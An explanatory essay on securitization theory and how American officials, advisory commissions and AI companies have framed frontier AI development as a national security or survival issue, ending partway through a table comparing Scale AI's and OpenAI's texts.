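# Securitization theory and frontier AI development

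## What does it mean to securitize an issue?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, and so accept measures they would ordinarily refuse. The term comes from the academic field of international relations and is unrelated to the financial term for bundling loans into tradable assets. Researchers, mostly in Europe, have applied the idea mainly to migration, religion, climate change and epidemics. Baele and Thomson report in *Securitization Theory* that the European journal *Security Dialogue* has published more than seventy articles on it since 1995, compared with three in the American *Security Studies* and none in *International Security*.

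Researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the theory as the Cold War ended, which is why textbooks call them the Copenhagen School. One of them, Ole Wæver, set out the core idea in a 1989 working paper and again in a 1995 book chapter. He then expanded it into a full framework with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security* (1998), which is still the standard statement of the theory.

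Securitization theory emerged during a debate between security scholars who wanted to study only armies and war and others who wanted to add poverty, the environment, migration and much else. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected that the second group had kept two assumptions from the tradition they were attacking: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. He argued that if every harm to every person counts as a security problem, the concept covers all of politics and no longer distinguishes security problems from other political problems. He proposed studying instead what people do when they call something a matter of security.

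### Words that do things

He drew on the Oxford philosopher John L. Austin for that. In his 1955 lectures, later published as *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin pointed out that some sentences perform an action rather than describe something. A bride gets married by saying "I do", and people also use words to name a ship or leave a watch to a brother in a will. It makes little sense to ask whether such an utterance is true, but it can fail. For example, a passer-by who breaks a bottle against someone else's ship has not named it.

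Austin distinguished three aspects of any such speech act. The locutionary aspect is the words themselves. The illocutionary aspect is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning or promising. The perlocutionary aspect is the effect on listeners, who may become frightened or change their plans.

On Wæver's account, calling something a security problem is itself an act, like saying "I do" at a wedding. When someone who speaks for a state calls a development a security problem, they move it into a special category and claim a right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver's 1989 paper, which Baele and Thomson quote, describes the act as partly a threat "but also a kind of promise". The threat is directed at whoever is behind the development, while the promise is made to the people in need of protection and commits the state to spend more on this issue than it would on others.

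Wæver gives a historical explanation for why the word "security" has a force that "welfare" and "prosperity" lack. It names a long practice, modelled on war, in which states threaten one another and defend their independence. Drawing on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, he argues that entering a war is a political decision, but a state at war has to follow the rules of war, where the aim is victory and each side has reason to use everything it has. Because a state that loses such a contest no longer decides its own taxes or schools, the contest comes before every other question. Wæver thought this logic could be extended by metaphor to the economy or the environment, since it was a historical accident that the decisive means had so often been military.

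In securitization theory, security and insecurity both involve a security problem, so they are not opposites. A country is secure if it has a response to the problem and insecure if it has none, but either way it sees its situation in terms of threat and defence. The alternative to both is a condition in which nobody thinks about the matter in those terms, as Danes do not think about invasion by Sweden.

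Wæver argues that the facts alone do not settle whether people treat a danger as a matter of survival or as one problem among many. The danger can still be real, since a virus kills people whatever ministers call it. Wæver also grants that the word "security" achieves little for a government that lacks the soldiers or police to act on it.

### The parts of the framework

Covid-19 gives a convenient illustration of the parts, since Baele and Thomson regard it as close to a textbook case.

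The *securitizing actor* is the person or body that declares that something is threatened with destruction. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were "at war" with the virus, and Boris Johnson and Donald Trump used similar language. Heads of government are the usual actors, but the 1998 book also lists bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The last two can rarely take emergency measures themselves. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* (Floyd, 2020) describes arms manufacturers and environmental campaigners as requesting securitization, meaning that they speak of mortal danger to get a government to act on it, whether out of conviction or commercial interest.

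The *referent object* is the thing the actor claims to protect, and it has a recognized claim to survive. It is most often the state. Wæver held in 1995 that the concept of security always refers back to the state, but the 1998 framework is looser. It divides security into five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), each with its own typical referent objects. A national identity or a religious community can be the referent object in the societal sector, and a species or the planet's climate can be in the environmental sector. Scholars use the term macrosecuritization when the referent object is larger than any state, up to humanity as a whole.

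An *existential threat* is a danger to the survival of the referent object, the thing at risk, so what counts as one depends on that object. For a state, the threat is losing sovereignty, its capacity to govern itself. For a religious community, it may be assimilation, which can end the community without killing anyone.

The *audience* consists of those whom the securitizing actor has to convince. Floyd observes that the 1998 book hardly mentions the audience outside one passage, but that passage gives it a decisive role. Presenting an issue as an existential threat is only a securitizing move, and the issue becomes securitized only if the audience accepts it as such. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allow that acceptance may rest partly on coercion rather than on free and equal debate, but never on coercion alone, so the actor always has some need to argue the case. The audience varies with the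 political system and the issue. In a democracy the most obvious audience is the citizens, but a parliament or a body of technical experts may matter more.

This is in tension with the chapter published three years earlier, in which a security problem exists "when the elites declare it to be so". If elites can create a security problem just by declaring it, they don't need an audience. But if others have to accept the claim, securitizing an issue is more like persuading people than like naming a ship. Later scholars have developed rival versions of the theory from these two readings.

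*Functional actors* influence decisions about security without being the referent object or the actor who argues for defending it. This category is the least developed part of the framework. Buzan told Floyd by email in 2018 that the term had been "pulled out of the air" while he and his colleagues were writing the book. Most of its examples have other roles: armies carry out the emergency measures, arms firms ask for them, and polluting companies are the source of the threat. Floyd would reserve the category for those who endorse or oppose a securitization on behalf of other people, such as an expert community that lends credibility to a claim or refuses to. This definition is more useful than the original because it gives experts and critics a distinct place in the process.

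The last element is *extraordinary measures*, actions that break or bypass the rules that normally bind a government. In 2020 they included curfews, lockdowns, and an order by Trump on 2 April that had two cabinet secretaries coordinate the production of medical supplies. What counts as extraordinary depends on what was normal before, so a curfew is drastic in peacetime Paris but routine in a city under military occupation.

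### From a move to a success

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. A non-politicized issue is one that the state does not deal with and that attracts little debate. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments make decisions and spend money on it through the usual procedures and arguments. A securitized issue has gone beyond those procedures. Their 1998 book, as quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), describes the result as either "a special kind of politics or as above politics". Issues can move in both directions along the scale, and the return from emergency treatment to ordinary politics is called desecuritization.

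A securitizing move may get an issue no further than the middle of the scale. The framework names several facilitating conditions that make success more likely. It helps if the speaker follows the expected form by presenting a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. It also helps if the speaker has authority on the subject, as a defence minister does on missiles and a celebrity usually does not. Finally, some alleged threats, such as tanks massing at a border, need little explanation because they are historically associated with danger.

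Even favourable conditions do not guarantee that an attempt to securitize an issue will succeed. Sweden largely avoided the language of war in 2020 and appealed to individual responsibility instead. In countries that did adopt it, critics demanded more parliamentary scrutiny and less interference with personal freedom. The most dramatic failure in Wæver's chapter is that of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. For decades they had responded to unrest by declaring that the system's survival was at stake and acting on that claim, with the help of allied tanks if necessary. In 1989 this stopped working. Wæver locates the breakdown within the ruling elites, where nobody was willing to give the call to order any longer. He admits that analysts of speech acts, himself included, had not foreseen this, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

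His account of that failure also explains why leaders do not call every issue a security threat, since doing so makes failure more damaging to them. A government that calls a strike a threat to the state and then fails to stop it loses more than if it had treated the strike as a wage dispute.

### A power station and a missile

Suppose a country builds a coal-fired power station close to its border, and the smoke drifts across and kills about ten of its neighbour's citizens every year. Now suppose it had instead fired a single missile over the border and killed five.

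The government harmed by the power station would protest, go to court, and perhaps offer to share the cost of filters. A minister who proposed bombing the station would look unhinged. After the missile attack, an air strike on the launch site would be under discussion by the evening, and many people would think it justified. The number of deaths cannot explain the difference, because over a decade the power station kills a hundred people and the missile kills five.

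Part of the explanation is intention. Wæver, discussing whether environmental damage belongs under security, notes that such damage is generally unintended, whereas the tradition of security developed around contests of will, in which one side tries to force the other to give way. Smoke is a by-product of making electricity, but a missile looks like an attempt to coerce, and it raises the question of whether the country under fire can still defend its territory. A missile also arrives suddenly, and Buzan names speed and a sense of outrage at unfair play among the reasons military threats have traditionally taken priority.

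Yet five deaths do not endanger a state's existence any more than ten do. A government still has to claim that a missile strike threatens national survival, and others have to believe it, even if centuries of practice mean they need little persuading. The response depends on how the deaths are described. Suppose the government announced that its neighbour had deliberately sited the power station to poison the border region and drive its inhabitants out. The same ten people would die each year, but there would now be an enemy with a plan and a population to defend, and serious people would debate a military strike. Or suppose both governments agreed to treat the missile as a test launch gone wrong. Lawyers might then settle the matter with an apology and compensation.

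A sceptic can fairly reply that the two cases differ, because one missile may be the first of many and a power station will not suddenly start killing thousands. A government that bombed the launch site might be right to do so, and securitization theory does not settle whether it would be. The example supports a narrower claim, that the size of a harm does not determine how a state treats it, and that the state's response depends partly on somebody successfully describing the harm as a threat. Real cases show a similar mismatch. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of traffic, which kills far more people each year than terrorism does, although terrorism was used after September 2001 to justify mass surveillance and long wars.

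### Why Wæver wanted less security

The Copenhagen School regards security as generally a failure, although most people hear the word as a good thing. On this view, an issue needs emergency treatment because ordinary politics, meaning open debate, law and trade-offs between competing goods, has failed to deal with it. Other things being equal, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde prefer desecuritization. They call it the best option over the long run, which leaves room for emergencies that cannot be handled any other way.

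The first reason is that powerful people can abuse appeals to security. If naming a threat confers a special right to act, those in a position to name threats will always be tempted to do so, and Wæver thinks it is hard to stop them from using that right for their own ends. He compares opposing such an elite to playing a game in which the other side may change the rules at any time. He rejects the common reply that critics should expose the abuse and insist on the people's true security, because nobody has managed to define that security independently of those who claim to speak for it. In his view, the remedy is to appeal to security less often, and a better definition would not help.

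Wæver had watched this happen in Eastern Europe. Because the communist governments could classify almost any contact with the West as a danger to the system, people who wanted change had to limit their demands to avoid provoking that response. Western advocates of détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs, concluded that they had to reassure these governments to loosen their grip, since a government facing fewer outside threats would have fewer excuses for repression. Wæver's slogan for the approach was "less security, more politics!" He claims only that it may have softened the regimes enough for another kind of change to get through, not that it brought about the revolutions of 1989.

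His second reason is that the security label implies an attacker and a defence led by the state, whether or not these suit the problem. They suit pollution poorly, because it mostly has no attacker and easily crosses borders. Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which Baele and Thomson summarize, found similarly mixed effects. Treating the epidemic as a security issue brought attention and money, but it also favoured national responses over international cooperation and shifted the work from civil society towards armies and intelligence services.

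Escalation is a further danger between states. When one government arms itself against a threat, its neighbours cannot be sure that the weapons are for defence, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma.

Some writers on climate change disagree with the Copenhagen School's preference for ordinary politics. They think it has been tried for long enough and that only emergency treatment will release resources on the scale required. The disagreement is partly a factual one about how well normal procedures cope with a fast or very large danger, and the answer may well differ between issues.

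### Frontier AI developers and model weights

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They are private businesses with investors, and they may sell an army largely the same models they sell to hospitals, banks and schoolchildren.

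To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through many specialized chips, and software gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. This takes scarce hardware, a great deal of electricity and a staff of highly paid specialists. Once training ends, the weights are a set of computer files that are easy to copy. Anyone who obtains the files and has suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training, and can alter it, for instance to remove its safeguards.

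Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which is practically irreversible. Others keep the weights on guarded servers and let customers use the model only over the internet, so the company can watch for misuse and cut people off. A government that regards a model as essential to national power has an interest in which approach a company chooses and in whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. That government is treating the model, or the company behind it, as a strategic asset, meaning something to protect, direct or restrict for the sake of the state.

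AI companies can fill several roles in the Copenhagen framework. A lab that warns of a rival country's progress is making a securitizing move, or at least requesting one. The same lab may supply the tools a government uses to carry out its emergency measures. Officials who worry about stolen weights see the lab as part of what needs defending, while those who worry about the technology itself see it as the source of the threat.

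## How can one tell whether an issue has been securitized?

A researcher who follows Wæver's 1995 chapter needs only the text of a speech to show that an issue has been securitized, while one who follows the 1998 book also needs evidence that listeners accepted it. Other scholars think that both methods are wrong to focus on speeches, because officials can treat people as a danger for years without anyone making a speech about it. The choice of method matters a great deal for AI because ministers, generals and company executives constantly use the word "security" about it, and on the loosest definition they securitize it each time.

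### Who has to agree

A researcher who studies only speeches works with public evidence and does not have to guess what anyone privately believes. But this approach makes it hard to explain why some warnings are ignored, and it overlooks people who cannot safely speak. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, cite Lene Hansen's work on honour killings, where silencing can contribute more than speech to women's insecurity.

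Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 for giving the audience a more active role. Baele and Thomson describe his version as a correction to a top-down view of securitization. In his version, securitization is an exchange between a speaker and listeners, and the result depends on the circumstances and each side's power as well as the words.

Later scholars have struggled to say what acceptance looks like. The 1998 book requires only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that it offers no clear way to assess resonance. In a study of trafficking in Central Asia, Jackson proposed treating a change in policy as the sign of acceptance. But policies change by degrees, so someone still has to decide how large a change is enough.

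A claim may also have several audiences. Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, which have different expectations and can disagree. Roe found that Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support for invading Iraq in 2003 but obtained Parliament's formal agreement, which was what he needed. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka therefore recommend looking for the "enabling audience", whose consent empowers somebody to act.

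This rule is practical because it replaces a vague question about the public mood with a narrower one about who could have stopped the measure. It works less well where a leader can act alone. If a president only has to sign an order, the enabling audience may be a handful of subordinates, whose acceptance is hard to tell from obedience. Buzan and Wæver later wrote that the relevant audiences are very difficult to identify, which is awkward for a theory that makes successful securitization depend on them.

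### Security without speeches

Didier Bigo and other scholars, sometimes known as the Paris School, study what security officials do in their daily work. Borrowing from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Bigo describes police officers, border guards and intelligence officers as members of one "field", a social world with shared interests, shared methods and its own hierarchy. Members gain standing by convincing others that they know more about danger than outsiders do.

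Security professionals tend to take over related problems. In Bigo's account, migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking ended up on a single "security continuum". The same professionals dealt with all of them, and people stopped discussing them as questions of social inequality or global injustice. This can happen without a leader announcing that asylum seekers endanger the nation.

The tools used for security matter as much as the people who use them. Balzacq studied the databases European Union officials use to exchange information on internal and external security. He found that linking them drew in more officials, some of whom came to see themselves as security professionals. Basaran examined airport waiting zones, which look like an exceptional measure but often rest on ordinary laws. A procurement contract could work similarly. Once an intelligence agency has built its routines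 around one company's software, it has a reason to protect that company, even if no minister has ever called it vital.

Basaran's finding counts against the Copenhagen School's definition, which depends on a break with ordinary politics. A government that can do drastic things under everyday legislation never has to make that break. The Paris approach also has a weakness. If securitization can occur without a speech, an audience or a broken rule, it is unclear how it differs from any other work that police or soldiers do. The concept then starts to cover everything, which Wæver wanted to prevent. The approach is more convincing as a guide to what to look for than as a definition. It directs researchers to evidence such as which agency has taken over a problem and what tools it brought.

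### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry proposed separating risk from security. He defined a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible. Some earlier writers had suggested that risk was the new form of security, with governments taking exceptional measures against merely possible dangers.

Suppose a country's internet depends on two undersea cables. A hostile submarine near one of them is a threat that the government might send a warship to chase away. Dependence on only two cables is a risk, which the government can reduce by laying a third cable and keeping a repair ship ready, but can't remove with a warship. The government could also treat the cables as an ordinary spending decision and compare the price of a third one with the price of a hospital.

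*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) used this distinction to study how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapted that framework to American texts about AI. The framework compares three ways of handling an issue by their grammar (how people describe the issue), imperative (what they say must be done) and effects (what the description justifies).

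| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | An existential threat will directly harm something valued | Certain conditions could lead to harm | The issue is something a government can measure and adjust |
| Imperative | Defend against an outside threat | Improve governance and build resilience | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
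| Effects | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Justifies precautions, such as safety margins | Justifies compromises with other goods |

The signs of the threat column in a document are a named adversary and an urgent call to act. Signs of the risk column include discussion of underlying causes, everyday dangers and regulation. One document can contain both, and the same danger can appear in any column, because the table sorts descriptions of dangers and responses to them rather than the dangers themselves.

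Researchers disagree about whether the middle column is a kind of securitization. Corry treats risk politics as separate. Rhinard and his colleagues call it "risk-based securitization", and Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, place it on a scale between normal policymaking and the classic emergency. Corry's usage is clearer, since a third undersea cable does not require anyone to suspend a law. Still, risk-based framing is not necessarily harmless. Barquet and colleagues used planning documents and interviews to study flood planning and other adaptation work in four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. They concluded that the language of risk had taken politics out of the subject by leaving it largely to technical specialists. People may notice this less than a state of emergency. In their national study, Rhinard and colleagues found risk-oriented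 securitization that officials presented as business as usual.

### The precedent of computer security

Computer security is probably the closest precedent for AI in this literature. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered it in 1998 but set it aside, regarding the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempted securitization with no cascading effects on other security issues. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) argued that this judgement was out of date and described three distinctive features of the subject.

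Hansen and Nissenbaum call one form of securitization hypersecuritization. It typically involves a disaster scenario in which one failure sets off many others almost at once. In a 1996 exercise, the research organization RAND imagined Russians looting Western banks electronically, planes and trains crashing, power failing at airbases and cash machines breaking down. Nothing on that scale had ever happened. Nuclear strategists could point to Hiroshima, but people who warned about computers had to use an analogy, such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Hansen and Nissenbaum think the lack of a past disaster makes it easy for critics to accuse the speaker of exaggeration, but that the imagined disaster is so large that ignoring the warning also feels reckless.

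Speakers can make such scenarios more believable by connecting them with everyday experience. Hansen and Nissenbaum draw here on Balzacq's point that a speaker has to fit the message to what listeners already know. Few people have lived through a collapse of the banking system, but many have had a computer virus or a stolen card number. In June 2007 a server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency left 20,000 Danes without their medication. Officials also ask ordinary users to help defend the network while treating them as a weak point, since a careless user may let an attacker in. Some FBI officials suggested licensing computer owners.

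The remaining feature is technification, which means presenting an issue as one that only experts can resolve, and therefore as politically neutral. This changes what acceptance involves, because hardly anyone can check a claim about a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, whereas a citizen can form some view of tanks at a border. Most listeners can only decide whether to trust the person making the claim, who may work for a company or agency with an interest in the answer.

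### Four tests

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) asks when an argument about survival persuades listeners to tolerate rule-breaking they would normally reject. Most of these disputes involve that question, which breaks down into four tests.

1. **Claim:** somebody with authority on the subject says that a particular danger threatens the survival of a referent object. The word "security" is neither necessary nor sufficient.
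2. **Acceptance:** a relevant audience agrees, above all the one whose consent the measure needs. Votes, court rulings, opinion polls and compliance are all evidence, of varying strength.
3. **Measures:** a government does something that breaks or bypasses the rules that normally bind it. A new committee or a larger budget is not enough.
4. **Link:** the claim made the measures possible. It should come before them, the people who approved them should have relied on it, and no other motive should explain them equally well.

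An issue counts as securitized if it meets all four tests, while one that meets only the claim test has been the subject of a securitizing move. The measures test is stricter than the standard in the 1998 book, which requires only enough support to make emergency measures possible. The stricter test is more practical because it is much easier to establish what a government did than what people would have let it do.

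The hardest part is usually showing that the security claim led to the measure. A government may have drafted the measure years earlier and waited for an excuse, or a ministry may want to help a domestic industry and find that describing the issue as a matter of survival speeds things up. In the second case, the claim may still have mattered if the measure would have failed without it. Researchers therefore need to look at drafts and rejected versions of the policy as well as the speech that announced it.

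Hansen and Nissenbaum treat computer security as a case of successful securitization. They cite a presidential commission in 1996, the prominence of the subject in the Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy in 2003 and a NATO-backed centre in Estonia in 2008. But governments routinely create commissions and strategies, and the 2003 strategy even stated that the federal government should not intrude into homes, small businesses or universities to secure their networks. The digital surveillance that followed September 2001 comes closer to meeting the measures test, but its supporters justified it mainly by the war on terror, so the link to warnings about computer networks is weak. Under these tests, and on this evidence alone, computer security was a high political priority but had not clearly become securitized.

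### A British institute changes its name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government had set up the institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models. The renamed institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and run a joint team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, which oversees policing and borders. Kyle said the institute's work would not change and presented the announcement as part of the government's plan for economic growth.

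Someone who thinks a declaration is enough could call this securitization, because Kyle, a minister with authority on the subject, replaced the word "safety" with "security" in front of defence officials. But even a speech-act theorist might hesitate, because Kyle did not say that Britain would cease to exist as an independent country unless it acted at once. Fraud does not threaten a nation's survival, though a biological weapon might.

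Those who emphasize the audience would find little to study. The announcement did not need a vote in Parliament and gave the institute no power to compel companies to hand over their models. It broke no rules, so an audience had only a new name and a narrower list of topics to accept.

The Paris School would take the most interest in the announcement. The Home Office and the defence laboratory were joining work on a technology that civil servants in the technology ministry had been handling, and the list no longer included a question about fairness. This resembles how the security professionals Bigo describes take over a neighbouring problem. But the institute had been studying cyber and biological misuse before it changed its name, so the announcement may have described a shift that had already happened.

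Under Corry's distinction, testing models for dangerous abilities belongs under risk because it is mostly precautionary. But Kyle also spoke of people who would turn AI against Britain's institutions, which introduces a rather vague adversary.

The renaming falls well short of meeting the four tests. It partly meets the claim test but fails the measures test, so there is no extraordinary measure to which the link test could apply. It was at most a weak securitizing move, combined with a risk-based programme and a larger role for security agencies. This conclusion would change if a government used emergency powers to seize a company's models and justified the seizure with such warnings.

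### Is the theory testable, and does it deny real dangers?

Critics object that nobody can prove the theory wrong, because the theorist calls a warning a securitization if it leads to emergency measures and a failed move if it doesn't. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka concede much of this. They warn that as long as the criteria for acceptance stay vague, researchers will struggle to show that one explanation is better than another. They also report that scholars have mostly studied successes, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes a success from a failure.

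The objection is right about the definition, since no event can refute a definition. It is weaker against claims about particular cases. If somebody says that fear of a rival made an emergency order possible, and the archives show that officials had already approved the order for commercial reasons, the claim is false. General predictions, such as that warnings succeed more often when they name an enemy, are also testable in principle. Testing them would require a sample that includes failed warnings, so for now they deserve only modest confidence.

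A danger can be real even if security is a social construction, because people can exaggerate a real danger, ignore it or describe it accurately. Other critics suspect that calling security a construction means calling the danger imaginary, and some theorists do go further than they need to. Buzan had defined hypersecuritization partly as a tendency to exaggerate threats, but Hansen and Nissenbaum removed exaggeration from the definition because it implied that some threats are real and not exaggerated. Their position makes sense for someone who studies only how people argue, but it is a poor basis for judging a government's response, because nobody can say whether a measure is proportionate without some estimate of the danger. The four tests establish whether people have accepted a claim and acted on it. Finding out whether the claim is true requires separate evidence from engineers, biologists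 or intelligence analysts.

The facts also affect whether a securitizing move succeeds. In 2007, after Estonia removed a Second World War memorial, attackers disrupted government and company computer systems there. Commentators called the attack the first war in cyberspace, and NATO declared the protection of information systems a crucial part of its military modernization. People who had warned about hypothetical attacks for more than a decade could now cite a real one.

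## Who has presented frontier AI as a matter of national survival?

Most Americans who speak of an AI race with China talk about leadership, dominance or winning, and do not claim that the United States could cease to exist as an independent country. A country can lose its lead in an industry without losing its sovereignty. The race becomes a question of survival only if one also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will gain an advantage nobody can reverse. Since 2017, company executives, advisory commissions and officials of both parties have argued that a race is under way, but only some have relied on that assumption.

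### How the claim spread

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans reacted quickly. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, begins with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI contest with China to the space race. The Transformer journalist researched the piece with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who thinks the race is largely fictional, and two other colleagues. The choice of speakers therefore supports an argument, though most of their statements are on the public record.

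That same year, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to the *New Yorker*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

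Other executives adapted the warning to their own circumstances. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he argued that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armies, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States by three to one. Both companies won large defence contracts in this period, and the Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Lobbying may have contributed to this increase, but the budget might have grown without the warnings.

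Companies that warn of a threat and sell the remedy have a credibility problem. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, had more authority, although its chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former head of Google and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 it concluded that the United States was not sufficiently prepared for Chinese competition. It asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

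### From rivalry to survival

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior officials in the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI. According to Transformer, popular ideas in Washington at the time were that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would hold a "decisive strategic advantage". The last idea connects a technological contest to national survival, because a state facing a rival with permanent military superiority might remain formally independent but could no longer refuse the rival's demands.

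Biden spoke more mildly in public. In his January 2025 farewell address, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, he warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that America should lead its development ahead of China. Axios reporters wrote the same month that every private conversation they had had with his senior officials came back to China.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they needed. Under this plan, authoritarian countries could become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior army equipped with AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the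 same year that the survival of the free world was at stake.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, turned this reasoning into a proposal. Its 2024 report, as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), recommended that the United States set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. Altman had made the same comparison seven years earlier, but to describe what China was supposedly doing. Although the commission could only recommend such a program, its proposal is one of the clearest securitizing moves in this history, because the original Manhattan Project was a secret wartime program subject to almost none of the usual controls on public spending.

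### The race under Trump

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose performance surprised many Americans. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said R1 proved that the race was competitive and that Trump had been right to remove a burden from American companies. Sacks was using the rivalry with China, which the Biden administration had used to justify restrictions on chip exports, to justify less regulation at home as well.

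Democrats in Congress used much the same language as Republicans. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI testified that he wanted sensible regulation that would not slow his industry down.

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and it describes victory as imperative. But some officials behind the policy did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For Sacks, winning meant the rest of the world using American chips and software rather than Chinese ones.

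On that definition, defeat would cost the United States exports and influence, and perhaps some intelligence advantages. These losses would be serious, but governments usually deal with them through trade policy. The administration kept using the language of an existential contest even though several of its officials rejected the premise that made it existential. Under the claim test, this makes the Action Plan a weaker securitizing move than its title suggests.

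### AI companies as something to defend

By 2026 officials were paying more attention to what China might take from American companies. On 16 April the House Select Committee on China published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), which set out eight findings on how Chinese companies obtain chipmaking equipment, chips and model capabilities. The first three concern legal purchases and remote access through foreign data centres. The others mostly concern smuggling, shell companies, the copying of models and weak penalties. The committee acknowledged using "steal" in a broad strategic sense that includes conduct existing law does not clearly forbid.

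The committee described China differently than most speeches about the AI race do. Its members argued that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western equipment, Western chips, and capabilities stolen from American developers. They thus presented China as a dependent rival that had to be cut off, and American AI companies as part of what the state had to protect. The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened one hearing by charging that China was willing to buy what it could and steal whatever it could not buy (Quaggin, 2026). A year earlier, the committee had called DeepSeek's chatbot "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" (The Washington Times, 2025).

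Three months after the April hearing, former officials asked the House Intelligence Committee to have the intelligence services do more to protect AI companies from Chinese spies. They testified at a hearing that, according to Defense One (2026), reviewed threats to the country in the twenty-five years since September 2001. The witnesses were treating the protection of private laboratories as a national security concern, alongside the long-standing concerns of terrorists, hostile armies and foreign agents.

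A spying case at OpenAI soon gave officials a concrete example. According to prosecutors, an employee hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco in late September 2026. RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish report based on the BBC's, reports that staff found the device on 30 September, two days after it was installed. The employee allegedly came back to check on it on 5 October, and the same day security guards found a bag containing his papers and a second, similar device. Prosecutors charged the man, a Saudi national, with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

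OpenAI described protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance" in a statement about a Saudi employee charged with bugging its headquarters (Quinn, *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*). In the same statement, the company reported no sign that the employee had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. FBI director Kash Patel said the aim of the alleged bugging was to capture conversations about superintelligence.

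Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, discussed the case in a television interview reported by Asianet Newsable. He took it as evidence of how far people would go "to try and supplant our leadership", and he warned of both commercial and state-sponsored espionage. But he did not say that a state was behind this device, and the rivals he named were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, not Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, the case shows that insiders can get close to a developer's secrets. A commercial competitor might want those secrets as much as a foreign government would, so the case supports Clayton's general warning about espionage better than it supports a claim about national survival. The government has also responded with an ordinary criminal prosecution.

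### Two company texts

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post*. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Later that year, OpenAI sent the government its comments on the forthcoming Action Plan. Transformer counted more than thirty mentions of China in the document and found that OpenAI invoked the rivalry in every policy proposal.

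| Element | Scale AI's advertisement | OpenAI's submission |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Wang, head of a data supplier and defence contractor | OpenAI, a frontier AI developer |
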